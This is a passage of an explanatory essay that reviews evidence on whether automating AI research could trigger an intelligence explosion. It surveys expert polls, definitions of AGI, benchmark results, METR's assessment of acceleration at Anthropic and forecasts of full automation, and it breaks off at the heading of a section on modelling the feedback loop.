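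The same institute helped METR, an organisation that tests AI models, with a pilot study that addresses the intelligence explosion more directly. METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. This question separates one component claim from another, but the groups were very small.

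### Interviews about an intelligence explosion

Interviews are better at bringing out people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

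These 25 people are not a random sample of AI researchers, and almost all of them had some connection to the subject because of how the team found them. Seven came from a search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and eight came from workshops, many on related subjects. The other ten came through personal contacts and participants' recommendations, although the team did ask for people who might disagree. Field alone developed the categories for analysing the interviews, and the AI model Claude sorted participants' positions for the paper's charts. Nobody independently sorted the same transcripts, so there is no measure of how often another reader would have disagreed.

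Of the 25 participants, 23 were "comfortable discussing, or at least speculating" about an intelligence explosion as if it followed naturally from automating AI research. This does not mean that 23 expected one. The interviewers asked participants whether they did, but the paper's charts show opinions on other matters: whether labs will release their research models, how clear the path to automation is, how serious the risk is, and whether governments should set limits. Sixteen of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, and Field and colleagues explicitly make no claim about a consensus.

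Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but a person can consider a risk severe without thinking it likely. The interviewers had also defined the technology broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which is much less than replacing the researchers.

### Labs, universities and other groups

In the interviews, most researchers at frontier labs saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through step-by-step improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Lab researchers said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One PhD student thought most AI researchers don't consider the problem.

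There are at least three possible reasons for this divide. The first is that lab researchers have better evidence. One said that people inside the labs had watched the models improve for years and had seen argument after argument for a slowdown turn out to be false. The second is that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to leave a university for a lab. The third is that incentives could distort opinion on both sides. Labs need to impress investors, and an academic who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", as one participant put it.

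The interviews can't show which of these explanations is right, because all three predict the same pattern. Former lab employees might help, since they have inside experience but are no longer paid by the lab. The four in this study had mixed views of the path to automation. That hints that current employment affects people's views, but four people are far too few to show it, and some may have left because they had doubts. The divide also has exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher expected gradual change rather than a sudden takeoff.

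Experts and superforecasters differ less. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the two groups usually make similar forecasts on the LEAP panel, but where they disagree, the experts tend to expect more progress. Selection could explain this as well, because people who expect little from AI seldom make a career of it. But the benchmark results favor the experts, because when both groups guess too low, the group that expects more progress is closer to the truth.

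The evidence on national differences is thin. Field and colleagues report impressions from a few people and call them speculative. A professor from China told them that people on the social network Weibo don't believe an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese AI companies care mainly about applications that make money. Participants with links to Germany and the United Kingdom also described more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley.

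They also seem to conflict with the AI Impacts surveys, in which researchers who studied in Asia expected human-level AI sooner, but both findings could be correct. Asia is much larger than China, and many people who took a first degree there now work elsewhere. Someone can also expect AI to match people soon and still doubt that it will then improve itself explosively.

### The joint paper of September 2026

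The closest thing to a statement of agreement on the intelligence explosion is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its 22 authors come from both labs and universities. They include the academic AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

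The authors are most confident about the automation of AI research, and write that AI is on track to do most, and possibly all, of this work within a few years. They are more careful about what would follow, saying that "preliminary evidence suggests" that automation could set off an intelligence explosion. They describe four things that could slow or stop one: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say that direct evidence on slow processes is lacking.

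Their firmest conclusion is that policymakers should find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and limit an explosion, and prepare society for its effects. This advice can be sound even if an explosion is unlikely, because a government can reasonably prepare for a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening if the damage would be great enough.

The paper gives no probability or date for an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't report what each author believes. Authors who disagree widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is could all sign a sentence saying that it "could" happen. The 22 authors joined because they wanted to make this argument, so their number can't show how common the view is among AI researchers. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz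 signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures do not commit OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

Headlines can easily lose some of these conditions. Stan (2026) took the title *The window for action may close* from the paper's last sentence, which begins "Once an intelligence explosion begins". The title omits that condition, so a warning about what would happen during an explosion sounds like a warning about the present. GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, keeps the word "could" in its summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, and attributes the idea that AI research might be fully automated within a few years to "some experts".

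The paper does have one advantage over the surveys because its authors had seen much more recent evidence. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The researchers who answered AI Impacts in December 2024 and the 25 whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 could not have taken this into account.

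## The claim that AI can match people at all intellectual work

Anthropic's figure of 26% describes one kind of work at one company. The first component claim is much wider, covering all intellectual work. People who forecast when it will come true have not always meant the same abilities.

### Breadth and level

Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level is how well it does each one. A chess program plays chess at a very high level but can do almost nothing else. A ten-year-old can do far more kinds of task but would lose every game to the program.

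In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this distinction into a scale, calling level "performance" and breadth "generality" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the grades in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "competent" general system performs as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, reached the virtuoso grade only at Go. The general-purpose systems of 2024 reached only "emerging" AGI, the grade below competent.

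This scale has several levels of ability but only two of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of breadth instead. Their version can classify systems such as one that has mastered law, programming and mathematics but can't design a poster or teach a class. That system isn't narrow, but it doesn't match people at all intellectual work either.

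A single score can also hide uneven abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

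The 57% is a simple average, so full marks in one ability can make up for a zero in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that such an average hides how uneven the abilities are, and proposes a range of averages in which high scores make up less for low ones. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would reduce GPT-5's total to zero because of its one zero. Neither average suits every kind of work, since a translator who can't form new memories may still translate well, but a project manager with the same problem couldn't do the job.

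### What an intelligence explosion needs

An explosion in AI progress does not require AI to match people at all intellectual work. As Chalmers noted, a system well below human level overall could start the loop of AI improving AI. It could be very bad at negotiating or drawing, for example, as long as AI research did not depend on those skills.

The wider consequences do require AI with a broader range of skills. AI systems that excel at AI research won't cure a disease unless their skill carries over to medicine. It could carry over directly, because AI research and biology both involve statistics and experimental design. It could also carry over indirectly, if the systems build a separate one for biology. The indirect route needs suitable data and a way to tell good results from bad ones. A computer can check in seconds whether a program runs, but it may take years to find out whether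 a new way of running a school works.

Even a very general AI system might change little at first. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that to transform society, a technology also has to keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

Doubts about AI's breadth therefore matter less for an intelligence explosion than for the claim that AI will far surpass people and change history.

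### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, rejected the intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence is always specific to a situation. Human brains suit human bodies and lives, and much of what people achieve depends on language, tools and other people. If so, nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent by improving the brain alone.

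Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence more formally as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two programs play a new game equally well, but one needed a hundred practice games and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent, provided they started with the same knowledge. Because every such measure covers only some range of tasks, Chollet concluded that researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence.

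The 2017 essay also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the real world has patterns, unlike a random selection of all possible problems, and that some methods find more of these patterns than others.

Yudkowsky's example is predicting a coin. A fixed guess of 73% for heads is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, it gives the chance of heads on the next toss as

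*(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)*

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 151/227, or about 67%. The rule can estimate the bias of any coin, but it doesn't take the order of the tosses into account. If the tosses repeat heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on about one third for heads, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every toss. None of these methods can beat 50% on a fair coin. But in a world with patterns, a person is more general than Laplace's rule, and the rule is more general than the fixed guess.

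Yudkowsky also thought the objection would wrongly imply that people are no more intelligent in general than chimpanzees. Both have brains that suit their situations, yet only people have walked on the Moon.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history. But he pointed out that humanity has made a lot of progress in 200,000 years, so simulating larger numbers of average people at faster speeds would accelerate science. He thought better tools were more likely than simulated people to bring about that acceleration.

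Barak's point is more useful here because it doesn't require AI to be completely general. To match people at all intellectual work, AI needs only the range of abilities that people have. Chollet's objection counts against a mind that can solve every possible problem, which this claim doesn't require.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises the further difficulty that "human-level" has no exact meaning. Researchers have not agreed on which tasks to include, how to combine the results, or how much time and computing power to allow. The paper is right that this rules out a mathematical definition, but most useful concepts don't have one. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion doesn't require intelligence to be any less fuzzy than other concepts. Forecasters can also avoid much of the vagueness by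 specifying which occupations AI must match and how well it must do the work.

Part of Chollet's objection still holds, because AI needs some experience of each kind of work and no theorem establishes how much. Yudkowsky is right that this doesn't have to mean three decades, but AI may still need more than the three days AlphaGo Zero took to become better than any person at Go. AlphaGo Zero learned that fast because it could play against itself at high speed and always find out who had won, and nobody can rerun a court case or a childhood in this way.

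Some researchers think that AI would have to get this experience through a body. The chapter on robots in a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, and that a system can test what causes what by acting in the world. But the chapter accepts that learning about causes does not strictly require a body, and it finds no intrinsic obstacle, so far, to robots that perform as well as people.

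### What experts expect

The most precisely worded forecast comes from the LEAP panel. In the round that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes, panellists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they would expect this, assuming that it happens. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

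- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such professionals perform.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming it happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

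These figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%, because the 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. The overall chance passes 50% in the later 2050s and reaches 60% by 2065. This calculation is rough because it treats medians from two questions as one person's forecast.

The remaining 20% includes cases where AGI arrives after 2100, where wars or bans prevent it, and where a panel can't agree on whether it has arrived, so it doesn't measure how many experts think AGI is impossible.

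AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave an estimate of 2047 for when AI could do every task, and 2116 for every occupation. The 2050 date is close to the first estimate and far from the second, but the definitions differ.

| Definition | Breadth | Level | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Competent" AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Most tasks | Median skilled adult | No condition |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Ten mental abilities | Well-educated adult | No condition |
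| AGI (LEAP) | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | At most five times human labour |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |

LEAP's definition of AGI is lenient about cost and leaves out physical work, but it excludes systems that a company keeps private, and AI that falls short in even one occupation doesn't meet it. A frontier lab could therefore automate its own research well before the panel agrees that AGI exists.

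The panel may also be too cautious. In the same round, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI model would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But LEAP's date for AGI depends on the tasks AI does worst, and software is one of the areas where it does best.

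Polls of AI researchers are harder to interpret. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024 that asked whether people agreed that AGI "is inevitable". Of 4,260 respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The team deliberately did not define AGI. Its first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), had already noted "a sense of technological inevitability" in the field.

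A researcher who considers AGI 90% likely, or who thinks governments could ban it, has good reason to disagree that it is "inevitable", so the 24% who disagreed do not all think AGI is impossible. Some of the 51% who agreed may have had a fairly modest kind of AGI in mind. Still, the answers seem to reflect wider attitudes. Among those who rejected inevitability, 10% named hype as their main worry about AI, compared with 2% of those who accepted it.

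People often quote the AAAI panel's poll as evidence that researchers doubt AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, two thirds of them from universities. They could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots, so the 76% may come from a much smaller group.

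This result is compatible with the 51%, because a researcher can think AGI is inevitable and still expect it to need new methods. Of those who answered the AAAI questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, which means using explicit rules and logic.

The poll is now mainly of historical interest, because the "current approaches" were those of 2024 and early 2025, and AI's abilities have changed a great deal since.

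### What AI systems can do now

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of what Chollet means by intelligence. It consists of small interactive environments, like video games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

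That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, and Mowshowitz gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Even these lower scores undermine the idea that AI can do only what it has practised. But the difference between setups shows that a model's performance can depend heavily on the software around it.

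The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for two other leading models.

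That is a large improvement in 13 months, but Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on almost 59% of the projects. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a better result in every non-physical occupation, and against stronger professionals. A single project is also easier than a whole job, in which people spend years learning what their colleagues and clients want.

The models also still make mistakes on questions that are easy for people, although AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 such easy questions for *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). The five best models got 96% to 98% of them right on a single try. But when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra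 reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it probably makes AI look less reliable than it is on typical questions. Still, small error rates matter in long jobs. If a system does each step correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. To do long jobs reliably, it would need to notice and correct its own errors, as people do.

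*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect even a very capable AI to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks, because its strengths and weaknesses needn't follow the human pattern. So such failures alone don't show that it lacks general intelligence, and an excellent score on one kind of test doesn't show that it is good at anything else. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people.

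### Disagreements about definitions and about facts

If two people have a complete record of what an AI system can and can't do, and still disagree about whether it is AGI, they disagree about the definition.

Much of the argument over whether AGI already exists is about how to define it. People differ over whether physical work counts, whether AI has to match the median professional or the best one, and whether exceptional mathematical ability can make up for weak visual perception. More evidence won't settle these questions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the people who claim to have built AGI also choose the tasks used to prove it, and can widen or narrow that set afterwards.

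The same paper gives the best defence of judging AI by its work. If a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding something more can seem like mere metaphysics. This is a good answer for an employer who needs a job done now, but it is less helpful for predicting what AI will do next, because a system can do well on familiar tasks and fail when the tasks change.

Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers don't know how well AI's skill will carry over from fields where a computer can score millions of attempts to fields where feedback is slow and open to dispute. They disagree about how soon AI will be reliable enough to work unsupervised for months, and about whether it will need new methods to keep learning from experience.

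Chollet's definition suggests an experiment that bears on all three. Researchers could give an AI system and a qualified person the same unfamiliar job on the same day, with the same help, and compare their work after six months. If the AI did as well as the person in many different jobs, including those with slow feedback, it would be hard to argue that it lacked the breadth of a human mind.

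## The claim that AI can take over AI research

AI doesn't need every human mental ability to do AI research. Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate this research before most other work, because it happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success. The companies also have better data on their own work than on anyone else's, and automating it would give them a large advantage over their competitors.

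"AI is doing AI research" can describe three quite different stages:

- assistance, in which people do the research and AI speeds up parts of it, for example by writing code or finding errors
- delegation, in which AI does most of the tasks, including whole experiments, while people set the goals and check the results
- full automation, in which AI runs the entire cycle, from choosing what to study to training the next model

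In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers described roughly this progression. One lab researcher thought a model that is really good at coding would already be almost very good at AI research. A professor expected people to become the bottleneck and companies to try to remove them "by all means".

Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though the 25 were not a random sample. Several others, mostly academics, accepted that it was possible but were not very concerned about it.

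### The part that people still do

Suppose a researcher spends one day a week deciding what to try and working out what the results mean, and the other four writing code and running experiments. If AI did those four days of work instantly, it would be doing 80% of the work, and research would go five times faster because each project would take one day instead of five.

It could not go any faster than that, however good AI became at its 80%, because the researcher would still do the rest at the old pace. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law:

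*maximum speed-up = 1 / share of the work that people still do*

| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | People no longer set a limit |

Each share is a percentage of the original working time. Raising AI's share from 80% to 90% doubles the speed of research, as does raising it from zero to 50%. The speeds in the table are upper limits, because they are calculated as if AI's share of the work took no time. If AI did 80% of the work ten times as fast as a person, research would go only about 3.6 times faster.

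For the same reason, a large gain in one part of the work can add little to the whole. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had made engineering at the leading labs 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and progress also depends on computing power.

People's share of the work can shrink too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as the company's model Claude writes it. Anthropic has therefore started using Claude to review code as well. It tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website.

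### Research taste

Delegation leaves people mostly with judgement. Researchers call this "research taste", the ability to tell which problems matter, which experiments are worth running, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In the interviews, 15 of the 25 participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

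Two participants thought the difficulty was in judging ideas rather than producing them. A language model can write many proposals, but a lab can't test them all at full scale. One PhD student said that research ideas have a "long tail", with many mediocre ones and a few that matter enormously. Experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out those few, and the student thought this would be especially hard for AI models because they tend to learn what is typical in their data.

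It is also hard to train a model to choose good research directions, because it can take years to find out whether a direction was good, and the model therefore gets few chances to learn from its mistakes.

But if experts are also bad at picking ideas, AI doesn't have to be very good at it to replace them. It could also make up for somewhat worse judgement by testing more ideas, as long as the tests took few resources. One lab researcher thought the important threshold was whether a model could evaluate and rank its own answers. After that, the researcher said, human time would no longer limit progress.

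In *Automating AI Research*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and leaned towards Lego. Researchers mostly take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks and fix it. Radical ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come along only every few years. Clark didn't think AI could invent such ideas yet, but he expected that even fairly uncreative AI could push the field forward, though more slowly.

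The argument shows that radical ideas take up little of researchers' time, but those ideas could still account for much of the progress. If one idea every few years produced half of all the gains, an AI that could do everything except come up with those ideas would be a much poorer substitute for researchers than its share of the work suggests.

Clark also saw a weak sign that AI lacks creativity. Ten years after AlphaGo's "Move 37", a Go move that surprised experts, no insight by a newer system had clearly replaced it as the standard example of AI creativity. This is less convincing now because, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, AI has since helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Mathematics has an advantage over AI research, though, because a proof can be checked without waiting to see whether it works in practice.

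### Tests of AI as a researcher

AI does best when someone else has set a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

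The results are weaker for tasks closer to a researcher's whole job. Clark describes PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can improve small language models through further training. In April 2026, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions human researchers made. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, a later model, still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

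Anthropic has also let AI agents design their own experiments on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power.

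The agents proposed the hypotheses and tested them, which is evidence that AI can do more than execute other people's ideas. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Another of Anthropic's tests measures judgement directly. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

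The test included only moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were compared with the same human choices. It suggests that taste in small decisions improves along with other abilities. The test doesn't cover larger decisions, such as what a whole team should study for the next year.

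### What the labs report

Labs often announce how much of their code AI writes, but this is a poor measure of how much research it does. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is not the 80% in the example above. Code is only part of research, and Claude's share of the code doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

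Anthropic also says that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies a substantial gain. If the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree.

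Anthropic's other figure is more relevant to the claim. The share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, which is a very fast move from assistance towards delegation. People still supervised that 26% and were more closely involved in the other 74%, so this is not full automation.

If the 26% were a share of working time, having AI do all of that work would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the remaining work.

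Anthropic's staff think AI helps them a great deal. Shibu's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025, engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model put the figure at around 12 times.

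Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because people had answered informal polls with little effort and because making one person faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and question framing.

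Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that practically all parts of the company use AI, and that agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. This could mean either that AI assists researchers or that they delegate work to it. OpenAI had set a goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and The Indian Express reports that the company says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Those goals are good evidence of what OpenAI is trying to do, but not of how far it has got.

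Chan and colleagues also quote an equally broad account from Google, whose staff use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Using AI for a task could speed it up a lot or hardly at all.

The only estimate here for Google DeepMind is a guess. *My picture of the present in AI* put the lab's speed-up much lower because its models were substantially worse at coding and research and it probably used them less. According to the post, most of the lab's staff may actually use Anthropic's models, in which case the speed-up could be substantially larger.

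### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's findings at length.

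METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR also considered 1.3 or 3 times plausible. The estimate draws on an index of many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It was less sure how much AI had contributed, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This figure is separate from the earlier 80% figures and is not a share of the work. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice its old pace.

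Staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people rather than contributing on its own, though METR saw signs that AI's independent contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who likewise took the report to mean that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". A lab can therefore get a large speed-up long before AI takes over its research.

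The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Outsiders can't easily settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence readers have to rely on METR's judgement, particularly for the 80%.

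### Forecasts of full automation

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do AI research. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation, including AI research, by 2116. The survey predates Anthropic's first coding agent, so the forecast now mainly shows how distant the prospect seemed at the time.

More recent forecasts give much earlier dates, but they don't all describe the same event. In February 2026, a simple model by Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028, though such a system could still need people to choose the projects.

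Such extrapolations usually start from METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. One of the lab researchers interviewed in 2025 wanted to see AI complete 40-hour tasks and thought this might take five more doublings. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure. That figure requires success only half the time, and it falls to 3.1 hours at an 80% success rate. The measure also relies on tasks with a clear goal, and finding the right goal is much of what makes research hard.

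Clark puts the chance of fully automated AI research, or "no-human-involved AI R&D", by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By this he means an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He did not expect it in 2026, but thought that within a year or two a model might train its successor from start to finish, at least among models less advanced than the best.

The forecast is about what an AI system will be able to do, so a lab could have such a system and still keep people in charge of its research, for example because it didn't trust the system to work alone. Clark also leaves a chance of up to 40% that no such system will exist by then. He says he relied on public information, but he is a co-founder of Anthropic and so not a neutral observer.

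METR's report led some forecasters to expect full automation sooner. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz, who quotes Lifland's new forecast, thinks 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Three years is a big shift to base largely on one report about one company, especially when the report found that people still direct the research.

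These forecasts don't establish how much better each new model would be than the last. Clark's forecast could come true even if AI built a successor only slightly better than itself and took as long to do it as people do now.

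## The claim that each improvement speeds up the next

An AI system that can build its own successor creates a feedback loop, because the successor can do the same job better. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But many technologies help to produce better versions of themselves without explosive progress. Chan and colleagues give the example of engineers using better computer chips to run better chip-design tools.

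Each time AI improves itself, it gains research ability, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. If ability grows faster than difficulty, each improvement comes sooner than the last. If both grow at the same rate, progress continues at a steady percentage rate. If difficulty grows faster, progress slows down even though AI is still improving itself.

Feedback loops often grow quickly for a while and then reach a limit. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of smartphones, whose sales and capabilities rose sharply from 2010 until about 2015, when the market became saturated. Evolution also changes its own mechanisms, such as mutation rates, but this has not led to a biological singularity.

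A self-improvement loop can even be too weak to produce exponential growth. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers a machine whose rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, so that each doubling of intelligence adds the same amount to the rate. Between year 10 and year 100, such a machine would become about 20 times as intelligent, compared with 10 times if its rate of improvement stayed constant. The post's author, who has studied the theory of computation, finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns of this kind.

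So Good's argument needs numbers.

### A model of the loop

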